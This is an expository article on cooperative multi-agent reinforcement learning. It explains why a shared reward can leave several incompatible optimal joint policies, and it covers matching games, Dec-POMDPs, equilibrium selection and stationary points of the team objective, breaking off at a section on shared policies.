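# Why a shared reward does not settle what cooperating agents should do: multiple equilibria in multi-agent learning

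## Agents that share one reward: the basic terms

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a common environment and all receive the same numerical reward. Two robots pushing one box are a typical case. The smallest interesting problem of this kind has two agents, A and B, which each pick action 0 or action 1 without seeing the other's choice. If the actions match, both earn 10; otherwise, both earn 0.

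| | B plays 0 | B plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays 0** | 10 | 0 |
| **A plays 1** | 0 | 10 |

A and B have identical interests, but A's best action still depends on what B does. A should play 0 if B plays 0, and 1 if B plays 1. Averaging over B's possible choices does not help. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, used this game to study simple learners and observed that an agent whose partner picks at random will come to value both of its actions at 5.

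### Policies and equilibria in the matching game

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the matching game there is nothing to observe and only one choice to make, so A's policy comes down to a single number p, the probability that A plays 0. B's policy is likewise a number q. A joint policy is one policy for each agent, taken together as a combination, here the pair (p, q). The expected return of a joint policy is the reward it earns on average. Since the agents draw their actions independently, this is

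J(p, q) = 10[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)],

where pq is the chance that both play 0 and (1 − p)(1 − q) the chance that both play 1.

The matching game is a common-payoff game, in which every agent receives the same reward for every combination of actions. The prisoner's dilemma is not one, because a prisoner who betrays a silent partner gains while the partner loses. In a common-payoff game, a joint policy can be called optimal if no other joint policy has a higher expected return. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, a reference work that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, calls this the only reward structure in which "optimal" is unambiguous. This is true of the optimal value, but more than one joint policy can attain that value. In the matching game, "both always play 0" and "both always play 1" each earn 10.

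An agent's best response is a policy that earns the most when the other agents' policies are fixed. The return can be written as 10(1 − q) + 10p(2q − 1), so for a fixed q, A does best with p = 1 if q is above one half and with p = 0 if q is below one half. If q is exactly one half, every policy of A earns 5, so every policy is a best response.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which each agent's policy is a best response to the others. The matching game has three: both play 0, both play 1, and both toss a fair coin. The third earns only 5. Boutilier (2013), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, a paper of 1996 in a later online copy, made the same point about two agents that must both go left or both go right. If one of them tosses a coin, the other has no reason to do anything else. (The coin-tossing pair is also a saddle point of J,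 where the slope vanishes although a joint move would raise the return.)

Every optimal joint policy of a common-payoff game is a Nash equilibrium, though not every Nash equilibrium is optimal. If an agent could earn more by deviating from an optimal joint policy while the others kept their policies, the deviation would raise everyone's return above the optimum, because all agents share the same reward. This is impossible, so no agent can gain by deviating alone.

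An equilibrium does not always give the highest reward. Suppose matching on 0 still gives a reward of 10, but matching on 1 now gives only 5, and a mismatch still gives 0. If both agents play 1 and A alone switches to 0, the reward falls from 5 to 0, and the same holds for B. Neither agent can raise the reward alone, so both playing 1 is an equilibrium, even though it gives only half the possible reward. The agents can reach 10 only if they both switch at the same time.

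The loss from settling on the worse equilibrium can be arbitrarily large. In Garrido-Merchán's example, the agents receive a reward of 0 for one match, K for the other, and a negative amount for any mismatch. The match worth 0 remains an equilibrium however large K becomes. Conflict of interest, the usual explanation for a bad equilibrium, is not the cause here, because the agents share one reward.

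### From teams to decentralised decision processes

Economists studied agents with a common goal long before anyone trained such agents. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, proposed the team as a "particularly simple form of organization" and a starting point for the scientific study of organisations. The members of a team have the same interests, but they control different decisions and may hold different information. Shared interests are a strong assumption for a firm, where, as the economist Theodore Groves later noted, employees far down a hierarchy might well pursue objectives quite different from the organisation's. A designer of learning agents can impose the assumption simply by giving every agent the same reward.

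In team theory, a Nash equilibrium among members who share a reward is called person-by-person optimal, as *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals* (2025) notes. No member can improve the result by changing only their own policy, but the team might do better if several members changed theirs together. *Team Decision Problems*, which Radner and Marschak circulated as a discussion paper in 1955, was published in 1962. That year, Radner showed that a team has exactly one person-by-person optimal solution, which is also the best one overall, if no member's information depends on what the others do and the shared cost is smooth and strictly convex. The matching game is not in this class, because strict convexity would make a halfway compromise between two equally good joint policies better than either. The compromise between "both play 0" and "both play 1" is for each agent to toss a coin,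 which is worth only 5.

Boutilier brought the problem into artificial intelligence in the 1990s and extended it to many steps. The extension builds on the Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting over time. In that model, each action yields a reward and moves the environment from its current state to a new one with some probability. In Boutilier's multi-agent version, each action combines one choice from every agent, and all agents see the state and share the reward. Control theorists call much the same model a Markov team, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019).

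Boutilier also showed how to break such a problem into one-shot games, one for each state. The payoffs in each game are the long-run values of the joint actions available in that state. If the agents coordinate in every game, they carry out an optimal joint policy for the whole problem. But when a state has two equally good joint actions, the agents may face the matching problem again.

Real agents seldom see the whole state, and seldom see the same part of it. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 2000, named the model that allows for this: the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has become the usual formal statement of cooperative multi-agent learning. In the version that Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement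 Learning*, sets out, with symbols lightly adapted, its parts are:

- a finite set I of n agents;
- a set S of states, with a distribution b₀ over starting states;
- a set of actions Aⁱ for each agent i, where one action from each agent makes up a joint action a;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives a single number for the whole team;
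- a set of observations Ωⁱ for each agent i;
- an observation function O(o | a, s′), the probability that the agents jointly receive the observations o after a leads to s′;
- a horizon H, the number of steps;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of later rewards.

Agent i's policy πⁱ now maps its own history, the actions it has taken and the observations it has received, to a probability for each of its actions. The shared return of a joint policy is

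J(π¹, …, πⁿ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], with t running from 0 to H − 1.

Recent papers such as *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) use the same objective with minor differences in notation. They also write the probability of a joint action as the product of the agents' separate probabilities. In practice, this product is what "decentralised" means: no agent's choice can depend on what another agent has observed or on another agent's random draws.

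A one-step example from Garrido-Merchán shows what partial observation adds. Two rescuers are looking for someone who is equally likely to be trapped behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, then picks a door to enter. They score 10 if both find the victim, −10 if both enter the empty room, and a penalty if they split up.

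With a penalty of −2, the best plan is for each rescuer to follow its own signal, for an expected score of 5.36. A planner that saw both signals and directed both rescuers would get 6. With a penalty of −20, following the signals yields −0.4, and the rescuers do better to ignore them and always enter the same door, for a score of 0. The signals are equally accurate in both cases, so the best plan changes only because the penalty for entering different doors is larger. Under the heavy penalty, "always left" and "always right" are equally good plans, but if each rescuer commits to a different one, they will enter different doors every time.

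Finding an optimal joint policy is also computationally hard. Two agents that each have two actions and two possible observations per step have 16,384 deterministic joint policies over three steps, by Garrido-Merchán's count, and more than a billion over four. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time. The worst cases most likely require doubly exponential time.

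Their proof encodes a tiling puzzle as a Dec-POMDP in which the environment picks two squares of a grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent then chooses a tile for its square. The reward is 0 if the two choices pass a set of consistency checks and −1 if they do not. One of the checks is that agents shown the same square must choose the same tile, so the team can average 0 only if both policies encode the same valid tiling. When the puzzle has several valid tilings, an agent that follows one of them will sometimes fail with a partner that follows another. An agent with unlimited computing power could find all of these optimal joint policies and still not know which one its partner is following.

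### Training together and acting apart

Whether this matters depends on how the agents learn and how they act afterwards. Amato sorts the methods into three families.

In centralised training and execution, a single controller collects every agent's observations and issues a joint action, both during training and in use. It solves the matching game by issuing "0 and 0", which both agents follow. This approach requires constant communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

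In decentralised training and execution, each agent learns from its own actions, its own observations and the shared reward. The simplest such method is independent Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the reward from each of its actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Claus and Boutilier ran two such learners on the matching game, with random exploration that faded over time. Averaged over 100 trials, the pairs coordinated quickly, and about half of them settled on each match. Once chance had favoured one match, each agent's choices reinforced the other's. This works because the two agents learn at the same time. Amato points out that correct estimates alone are not enough, because if both of A's actions look equally good to A, and both of B's look equally good to B, the estimates give the agents no way to choose matching actions.

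Most current work belongs to the third family, centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use information that no single agent will have later, such as the true state and everyone's actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a "critic" estimates the value of joint actions during training and is not used after deployment. Each agent then acts on local information alone. In the matching game, a successful run ends with both agents playing 0 or both playing 1. Which action they settled on is stored only in their two policies, and an agent trained to play 0 will keep playing 0 with any partner.

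Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, is relevant here. Training maximises the team's return J, and researchers then commonly report that same return as evidence that the agents have learned to cooperate. In the matching game, a return of 10 shows that A's policy fits the B it trained with. An equally well-trained B from a separate run may have settled on the other action, and A earns 0 with that partner. Agents can therefore earn the highest possible return with their own training partners (self-play) and the lowest possible return with partners from other runs (cross-play).

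## Why one shared reward leaves several optimal joint policies

An agent that earns 10 with its training partner and 0 with an equally well-trained stranger need not have learned anything wrong. The result follows from four features of the matching game, which many larger problems share:

1. The best policy for an agent depends on the policies of its partners.
2. Two optimal joint policies can differ in every agent's part.
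3. The shared reward ranks those joint policies equally.
4. Each agent chooses its own part without seeing the others' choices.

Under these conditions, A may take its part from one optimal joint policy while B takes its part from another. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, formalise this for two agents with a common value function V. The agents have a selection problem if two joint policies π and π′ both maximise V but the pair (π₁, π′₂) does not. Here π and π′ are incompatible optima, and the poor result of mixing them is a coordination failure.

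Having several optimal joint policies is a problem only when an agent's best action depends on what its partners do. Suppose that A and B each have two buttons, and the team earns 10 as long as each agent presses either one. "Both press left" and "both press right" are both optimal, and the agents choose separately. If A presses left and B presses right, the team still earns 10, because each agent's two buttons are equally good whatever the other agent does.

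### The product-set condition

Let O be the set of optimal joint actions, and let Oⁱ contain every action that agent i takes in at least one member of O. If each agent picks freely from its own Oⁱ, the team can end up with any joint action in the product O¹ × … × Oⁿ. This product always contains O, but it may also contain joint actions that are not optimal. Separate choices are therefore guaranteed to produce an optimal joint action if and only if the product equals O. The same condition applies to policies.

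The product has four members in both the button game and the matching game. All four are optimal in the button game, but only two are optimal in the matching game.

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) called a game solvable if its equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that if a player swaps their strategy in one equilibrium for their strategy from any other, the result is still an equilibrium. Nash proved that the equilibria of a solvable game form a product set. One of the paper's examples of an unsolvable game is a common-payoff game in which two players each get 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not.

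A convention does not have to single out one joint action. In a variant that Boutilier mentions, A has a third action, 2, with the same effect as action 1, so the optimal joint actions are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The rule "B plays 1, and A plays 1 or 2" is enough to guarantee success, because it picks out a product set inside O. Nash called a set of interchangeable equilibria a sub-solution if no other equilibrium could be added without losing interchangeability. Every game has at least one sub-solution, and if it has several, the players need a way to choose one.

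A single agent in a Markov decision process does not have this difficulty. Wang and Sandholm (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, give the standard result that the agent can take any action with the highest Q*(s, a) in each state and still act optimally. Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If each of three states has two such actions, the agent has eight optimal deterministic policies, because it can choose in each state independently. Teammates cannot always choose independently of each other, because actions that each belong to some optimal joint action may not be optimal when combined.

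A team problem can be written as a Markov decision process whose actions are joint actions. Garrido-Merchán notes that people frequently read too much into this reduction. It preserves the optimal value and the optimal joint policies, but it does not tell separate agents how to each pick their component of the same optimal joint action. In general, they need a shared tie-breaking convention or a shared random seed to do that.

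Two players with completely opposed interests are also free of the problem. Let u be the amount that the second player pays the first, and let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria. The first player wants u to be high and the second wants it to be low, so

u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y).

Each step holds because one player's equilibrium strategy is a best response. The chain ends where it began, so all four values are equal. So x is also a best response to y′, and y′ to x, which makes (x, y′) an equilibrium too. If both players wanted u to be high, the argument would fail at the first step, because y would do at least as well against x as y′ does. Two opponents can therefore safely choose strategies from different equilibria, but two players who share a reward may not be able to. The guarantee for opponents does not extend to three or more players, even if their payoffs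 always add up to the same total.

### How much separate choice costs

Suppose that there are m equivalent conventions, each with a different action for every agent. The agents earn v if they all follow the same convention and w otherwise. If two agents each pick a convention uniformly at random, they match with probability 1/m, so their expected reward is

v/m + (m − 1)w/m = (v + (m − 1)w)/m.

In the matching game, the expected reward is 5 with two conventions and 1 with ten. With Nash's payoffs of 1 and −10, it is −4.5 with two conventions and −8.9 with ten. As the number of conventions m grows, the expected reward approaches w, and the value of the conventions hardly affects it.

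More agents make a match much less likely. Whatever the first agent picks, each of the other n − 1 agents picks the same convention with probability 1/m, so all n match with probability m^(1−n).

| Conventions | 2 agents | 3 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
| **3** | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| **10** | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |

The number of possible conventions also doubles with each separate two-way choice on which the agents must agree. Ten such choices give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conventions, and two agents choosing independently at random match on all ten once in 1,024 attempts on average.

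Wang and Sandholm give a game in which three agents each choose one of three actions. The team receives a reward of 10 if all three agents choose the same action, 5 if all three choose different actions, and −20 if exactly two agree. Of the 27 joint actions, three give 10, six give 5 and eighteen give −20, so agents that choose uniformly at random average about −11.1. They would do better under any of the nine equilibria, including the six suboptimal ones, which give 5.

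The formula m^(1−n) assumes that no two conventions share an action for any agent. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a "permutation game" in which every agent must choose a different action. With four agents and four actions, 24 of the 256 joint actions are optimal, so agents that each pick uniformly at random succeed 9.4% of the time. If the 24 conventions had no actions in common, the success rate would be about 0.007%. In general, when each agent picks uniformly from its own Oⁱ, the chance of an optimal result is the size of O divided by the size of the product set. This chance equals 1 exactly when the product-set condition holds.

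Real agents seldom choose uniformly. In the two-action game, two agents that each play their part of a favoured match with probability 0.9 coordinate 82% of the time if they favour the same match and 18% of the time if they favour different ones. Trained agents usually commit to one action, so each pair earns either 10 or 0. The figure for uniform choice is then the average over many pairs, provided that training reaches each convention equally often.

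### Planners, messages and near-ties

Under centralised execution, a central planner can solve this problem by choosing one of the optimal joint policies. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a scheduler for a fleet of warehouse robots sees everything and issues every robot's action. If the network becomes unreliable and each robot has only its own sensor readings, the robots must act separately.

The planner can still write a joint policy in advance and install one part in each robot. This works if all the parts come from the same plan. A second company could solve the same problem for its own robots and choose a different optimal plan, which would put the two planners in the position of A and B.

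A planner might also prefer not to commit in advance to one optimal joint action. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) considers two agents that must choose opposite actions, with a target policy that plays (−1, +1) half of the time and (+1, −1) the other half. Agents that randomise independently cannot carry out this policy, because if each plays −1 half of the time, they choose the same action half of the time. They can carry it out exactly if they share a random bit that determines each agent's action. Agents can also choose in sequence, each seeing the choices made before its own. In the four-agent permutation game, *Revisiting Some Common Practices* found that such policies covered all the optimal joint actions, while independent learners always settled on one. Both methods drop the assumption that agents choose without any common information.

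Agents can often settle the choice by communicating. Boutilier lists communication as one of three general remedies, alongside convention and learning. In the matching game, A only has to tell B "I will play 0". A has no reason to lie, because A would also lose from a mismatch.

However, some agents have no channel, and those that do must interpret the messages in the same way. With the shared random bit, one pair of agents may learn that 0 means (−1, +1), and another pair that 0 means (+1, −1). Each code works perfectly within its own pair. But if the first agent of one pair is matched with the second agent of the other, they will make the same choice and fail every time, even though both receive the bit correctly.

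Several joint policies can also be optimal when agents use past actions as signals. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-stage lever game in which two agents pick between two levers at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If one repeats and the other switches, they will pick different levers.

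Many joint policies tie exactly, even outside textbooks, because relabelling the actions leaves every reward unchanged. Driving on the left and driving on the right, for example, are symmetric in this way, so the two conventions must have the same value whatever numbers the designer chooses.

Near-ties can be just as harmful when agents have to estimate the rewards. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the shared reward is 10 if both choose 0, 9.9 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. If each agent independently misjudges which match is better 30% of the time, they will choose different actions 42% of the time and get an average reward of about 5.8. They would get 9.9 if both always chose 1, the slightly worse match.

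Noise also undermines a simple tie-breaking rule. Boutilier proposed that agents order their actions and take the first optimal one. Wang and Sandholm point out that agents with independently noisy payoffs may never perceive a tie, so they would never apply the rule. In Wang and Sandholm's own algorithm, agents treat joint actions as tied if their estimated values are within ε of the best, and they shrink ε more slowly than their estimates converge. In the long run, the agents agree with probability 1 on which joint actions are optimal. They then choose one by responding to each other's recent play.

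### Hi-Lo and the better equilibrium

Hi-Lo, a common-payoff game with two actions, is the standard test case for the intuition that rational agents will choose an equilibrium that is clearly better than the others.

| | B plays High | B plays Low |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays High** | 2 | 0 |
| **A plays Low** | 0 | 1 |

In experiments, almost everyone plays High. This is surprisingly hard to derive from the usual assumptions of game theory, which are that the players maximise their expected payoff and that this is common knowledge (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on). Gold and Sugden (2007) explain why in *Theories of Team Agency*. Each player should play High if they expect the other to play High, but the same is true of Low. Each expectation would be self-fulfilling, and the assumptions establish neither.

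If A and B have common knowledge of rationality, A cannot justify playing High by assuming that B's actions are equally likely because A knows nothing about B. Under that assumption, High is worth 1 and Low is worth ½, so A plays High. Gold and Colman (2018) reject this argument in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* because B is rational too and could follow A's reasoning. B would then play High for certain, which contradicts the assumption. Their objection does not apply if B really does act at random, in which case A should play High whenever B does so more than a third of the time.

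John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed a general theory of equilibrium selection in the 1980s, dealt with the gap by assuming that rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium when one exists. Such an equilibrium gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Gold and Colman object that this assumption only restates what needs explaining, and note that Harsanyi and Selten considered it a temporary solution.

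Harsanyi later abandoned the principle because of Robert Aumann's argument about a different game, the Stag Hunt. In Aumann's version, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Both hunting stag is payoff dominant, but a hunter should hunt stag only if the other is more than 7/8 likely to do the same.

The equilibrium in which both hunt hare is risk dominant. In a game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would take by deviating alone. That product is 1 × 1 for stag and 7 × 7 for hare. Aumann argued that an agreement to hunt stag would not help, because a hunter who intends to hunt hare still prefers the other to hunt stag and so would make the same promise as an honest partner.

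This argument does not apply to Hi-Lo, where a player who intends to play Low wants the other to play Low as well. Payoff dominance and risk dominance also cannot conflict in a common-payoff game with two agents and two actions. Let the better equilibrium be worth a, the worse one d, and the two mismatches b and c. Risk dominance compares the products of the losses from deviating, which are (a − b)(a − c) for the better equilibrium and (d − b)(d − c) for the worse. The first is larger because a is greater than d. Garrido-Merchán presents the two criteria as conflicting in the game with matches worth 0 and K, but by this definition the match worth K is both payoff dominant and risk dominant. Learners can still settle on the worse equilibrium, for example because of how their partners explore.

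Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden argued instead that people in such games ask "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?", which is called team reasoning. Gold and Sugden state it as an inference. If it is common knowledge in a group that every member identifies with the group, that every member wants to maximise the group's payoff, and that one combination of actions is the unique best way to do so, then each member should play their part in that combination. In Hi-Lo, this leads both players to High.

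Defenders of team reasoning say that it involves more than caring about others. Gold and Colman suppose that each player maximises a weighted average of both players' payoffs. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are always equal, so no choice of weights changes the game, and the players still face the same coordination problem. In *Cooperation, Fairness and Team Reasoning*, Duijf (2021) disputes the view that changing the payoffs cannot credibly reproduce team reasoning, and calls it the "incompatibility claim".

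The dispute matters less for artificial agents than for a theory of rationality. A designer can program the agents to find the best joint policy and play their parts in it, whether or not best-response reasoning would justify this. The rule works if the agents all follow it, all know the game well enough and find a unique best joint policy. The two matches in the matching game are equally good, so neither this rule nor payoff dominance can select one. Gold and Sugden expressly leave aside games without a unique best joint policy.

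More elaborate selection rules have the same limit. *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (2026) builds on Harsanyi's tracing procedure, which starts from a prior about how the players will act and follows the equilibria of auxiliary games towards an equilibrium of the original game. In the paper's variant, the players start by choosing uniformly, and the weight on their payoffs then increases. For two players, this variant selects the equilibrium with the largest sum of the square roots of the payoffs. In Hi-Lo it selects High, whose sum is about 2.83, over Low, whose sum is 2. In the matching game the two sums are equal, so agents need something besides the payoffs to break the tie, such as a label that stands out to both of them.

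### Conflicting preferences, credit and faulty rewards

The same low scores can arise when agents prefer different equilibria. Stastny and colleagues use a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but have different tastes. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the higher total, but Stravinsky divides the payoff more fairly, so even two well-meaning designers could disagree about which outcome counts as cooperative.

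The researchers trained agents on a repeated version of the game. Each agent followed a cooperative policy and punished partners who departed from it. In pairs trained to maximise the total payoff, the two agents averaged payoffs of 3.97 and 1.01. In pairs trained to avoid inequality, each agent averaged 2. When the researchers paired one agent of each kind, both averaged 0.

A common-payoff team can fail just as completely, but the remedy is different because agents with one shared reward have no bargaining problem. An agent in the matching game loses nothing by accepting whichever convention its partner prefers, whereas an agent that accepts either outcome in Bach or Stravinsky can be exploited. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a protocol in which agents announce the standards of fairness or efficiency they would accept, and the protocol picks at random from those they have in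 common. Agents that accept both standards avoid a breakdown, but each could gain by announcing only the standard that favours it, so mutual flexibility is not an equilibrium.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to the team's reward. It can be very hard in large teams, where each agent's contribution is difficult to detect. But solving it would not break a tie between optimal joint policies. In the matching game, A can know the whole payoff table and calculate that deviating alone would reduce the team's reward by 10, whether both agents are playing 0 or both are playing 1. Knowing its exact contribution therefore gives A no reason to prefer either action. A team with a single optimal joint policy may still have great trouble assigning credit.

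A tie can occur even when the designer has specified the reward correctly. A reward is wrongly specified if it favours behaviour the designer does not want. A designer who only wants two robots to meet, and does not care where, is right to reward both meeting places equally. The designer could add a small bonus for one place, but Garrido-Merchán cautions that extra rewards that depend on other agents' actions generally change the set of equilibria, and so create a different game. The bonus would in effect write a convention into the reward. It would help only agents trained with the same bonus. If a second designer favoured the other meeting place, the two designers' robots would never meet each other.

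## Stationary points of a shared objective

Even a single designer with one fixed reward cannot tell in advance which joint policy training will produce, because the shared return usually has several points at which learning can stop. The matching game is small enough to show all of them. With its payoffs divided by 10, and with p and q again the probabilities that A and B play 0, the return is

U(p, q) = 1 − p − q + 2pq.

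The expected return is linear in p for fixed q, with slope 2q − 1, and linear in q for fixed p, with slope 2p − 1. Its gradient is therefore (2q − 1, 2p − 1), which is zero only at (½, ½), where both agents toss a fair coin and the expected return is ½.

Substituting p = ½ + s and q = ½ + t turns the return into ½ + 2st. If only one agent moves, s or t is zero and the return stays at ½. If both move by the same amount, the return rises by 2s² when they move in the same direction and falls by 2s² when they move in opposite directions, so p = q = ½ is a saddle point. The return reaches its maximum of 1 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) and is 0 at the other two corners.

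So the return is linear in each agent's policy when the other's is fixed, but it is not concave in the two together. A concave function's value at the midpoint of two points is at least the average of its values at those points. Here the return is 1 at each of the two maxima but ½ at their midpoint. A concave objective may have many maxima, but it cannot have a saddle point or a local maximum that is not global.

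The problem arises because the agents randomise independently. If a central controller could choose the probabilities xᵢⱼ of the four joint actions directly, the return would be x₀₀ + x₁₁, the total probability of a match, which is linear and has no inferior local maximum. Agents that randomise separately can only produce distributions in which x₀₀x₁₁ = x₀₁x₁₀. These distributions form a curved surface that contains "both play 0" and "both play 1" but not the even mixture of them. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, show that the distributions a team can produce do not in general form a convex set.

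Gradient ascent moves each agent a small step η along its own slope. In the matching game, each step multiplies s + t by 1 + 2η and s − t by 1 − 2η, until an agent reaches the edge of its range. The agents therefore become more alike and move away from the line p + q = 1. Pairs that start above the line end up both playing 0, and pairs that start below it end up both playing 1. Each outcome has probability ½ if the starting point is uniformly random. Only pairs that start exactly on the line reach the saddle, but pairs that start close to it can take a long time to leave. With steps of size 0.01, a pair that starts with p + q one millionth above 1 needs about 700 steps to reach the corner.

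### Four kinds of point

This section distinguishes four kinds of joint policy, which are optimal joint policies (global optima), joint local optima, Nash equilibria and stationary points. At a joint local optimum, no small change to the agents' policies raises the return, even if several agents change at once. At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise the return by changing its policy alone, whether the change is small or large. At a stationary point, no permitted small change raises the return to first order.

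In a one-shot common-payoff game where agents choose their action probabilities freely, every global optimum is a joint local optimum, and every joint local optimum is a Nash equilibrium. The Nash equilibria are exactly the stationary points, because the return is linear in each agent's policy. If an agent had a better response, even a small move towards it would raise the return in proportion to the size of the move.

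A stationary point need not have a zero gradient. At the corner (1, 1) of the matching game, the gradient is (1, 1), so the return would rise if p and q could exceed 1. But they cannot, and every small permitted move lowers the return.

| Joint policy | Return | Zero gradient | Nash equilibrium | Joint local optimum | Global optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching game, both play 0** | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
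| **Hi-Lo, both play Low** | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Matching game, both toss a coin** | ½ | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Matching game, A plays 0 and B plays 1** | 0 | No | No | No | No |

In Hi-Lo, with payoffs of 2 and 1, agents that move gradually from both playing Low to both playing High get a lower return before they get a higher one. If each plays High with probability p, the expected return is 1 − 2p + 3p², which is below 1 for p between 0 and 2/3.

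A Nash equilibrium can fail to be a local optimum even when no agent randomises. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two agents each choose a, b or c. The team earns 1 if either agent plays a, slightly more (1 + ε) if one plays b and the other c, and −10 if both play b or both play c. When both play a, neither can change the return alone. If one shifts a small probability δ to b while the other shifts δ to c, the return rises to 1 + εδ², but an agent that considers only its own changes will never find this improvement.

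### When a stationary point must be optimal

Radner's theorem of 1962 rules out all of these inferior points for some static teams, in which no member's action affects what another observes. In the form that Yüksel and Saldi give, which includes a later extension by Krainak and colleagues, the team minimises an expected cost J, the average of a cost c that depends on the members' actions and on chance. The theorem requires that:

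- each member i chooses a real number or vector without bounds, using only its own observation yⁱ;
- c is convex and continuously differentiable in all the members' actions taken together;
- J is bounded below, and is finite at the joint policy in question;
- for every alternative with finite cost, the marginal cost of each member's action times the change in that action has a finite expectation.

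A joint policy γ* is stationary in this setting if each member's expected marginal cost is zero given what that member observes. Under the conditions above, every stationary joint policy is globally optimal. If c is strictly convex, a stationary joint policy is also the only optimum.

The proof is short. A convex function lies above its tangents, so for any other joint policy γ,

J(γ) − J(γ*) ≥ Σᵢ E[∇ᵢc(γ*) · (γⁱ(yⁱ) − γⁱ*(yⁱ))],

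where ∇ᵢc is the marginal cost of member i's action. Once yⁱ is known, the change in member i's action is a fixed quantity, and the expected marginal cost that multiplies it is zero. Every term on the right therefore vanishes, and γ cannot cost less than γ*. A member's own first-order check is enough because convexity rules out any further gain from a joint change.

Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, study a problem of this kind. Each of n agents chooses how much, xᵢ, to draw from a shared resource, and the team pays

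Σᵢ(½axᵢ² − θᵢxᵢ) + ½b(Σᵢxᵢ)²,

where a is positive and b is not negative. Agent i sees only its own need θᵢ, and the needs are independent and average zero. If the others' draws average zero, agent i's best response is θᵢ/(a + b). When all agents follow this rule, nobody can improve alone, and strict convexity makes it the best joint policy as well. Two designers who each solved this problem would install the same rule, so their agents would work together at once.

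The matching game breaks the convexity condition, as the point halfway between its two optima shows. It is static, since the agents observe nothing. Its cost, 1 − U = p + q − 2pq, is smooth and bounded. (Its actions are not real numbers, but replacing them with probabilities gives each agent a continuous choice.)

The cost must be convex in the actions jointly, not just in each action separately. Suppose that two agents choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1 to maximise a shared return of −x² − y² + 4xy. If one agent chooses 0, the other's unique best response is 0, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. Yet if both choose t instead, the return is 2t², which reaches 2 at (1, 1).

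Smoothness matters too. Suppose the agents minimize the shared loss 2|x − y| + ½x² + ½y², which is strictly convex but has a kink where x = y. The best outcome is x = y = 0, but x = y = 1 is also an equilibrium. An agent that moves alone from 1 towards 0 raises the disagreement term by 2 per unit and lowers its own quadratic term by at most 1 per unit. By the same argument, every pair of equal numbers between −2 and 2 is an equilibrium.

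If a shared loss is convex but not strictly convex, every stationary point is a global minimum, but there may be more than one, and agents that choose their actions from different minima can miss them all. Suppose one agent chooses x, the other chooses y, and the loss is (x + y − 1)². Every stationary point has x + y = 1 and zero loss, so the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both optimal. If the first agent takes x = 0 from the first pair and the second takes y = 0 from the second, the loss is 1.

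Most Dec-POMDPs also fall outside the theorem because actions change what other agents observe. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2014) recounts the standard example, Hans Witsenhausen's counterexample. The cost is quadratic, and the second agent sees the first agent's action through normally distributed noise. The second agent's best response is an estimate based on this noisy signal. Substituting that response into the expected cost makes the cost non-convex in the first agent's policy. An optimal joint policy exists, but it is not linear, and its explicit form is unknown.

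### Teams whose members share a policy

Designers often train one policy and give every agent a copy. This shrinks the search space and changes which points are local optima, because the copies can only change together. Emmons and colleagues ask how good a local optimum of this restricted search is once the agents can use different policies. In their work, a symmetry swaps players who have the same actions, and the swap leaves the payoff unchanged.

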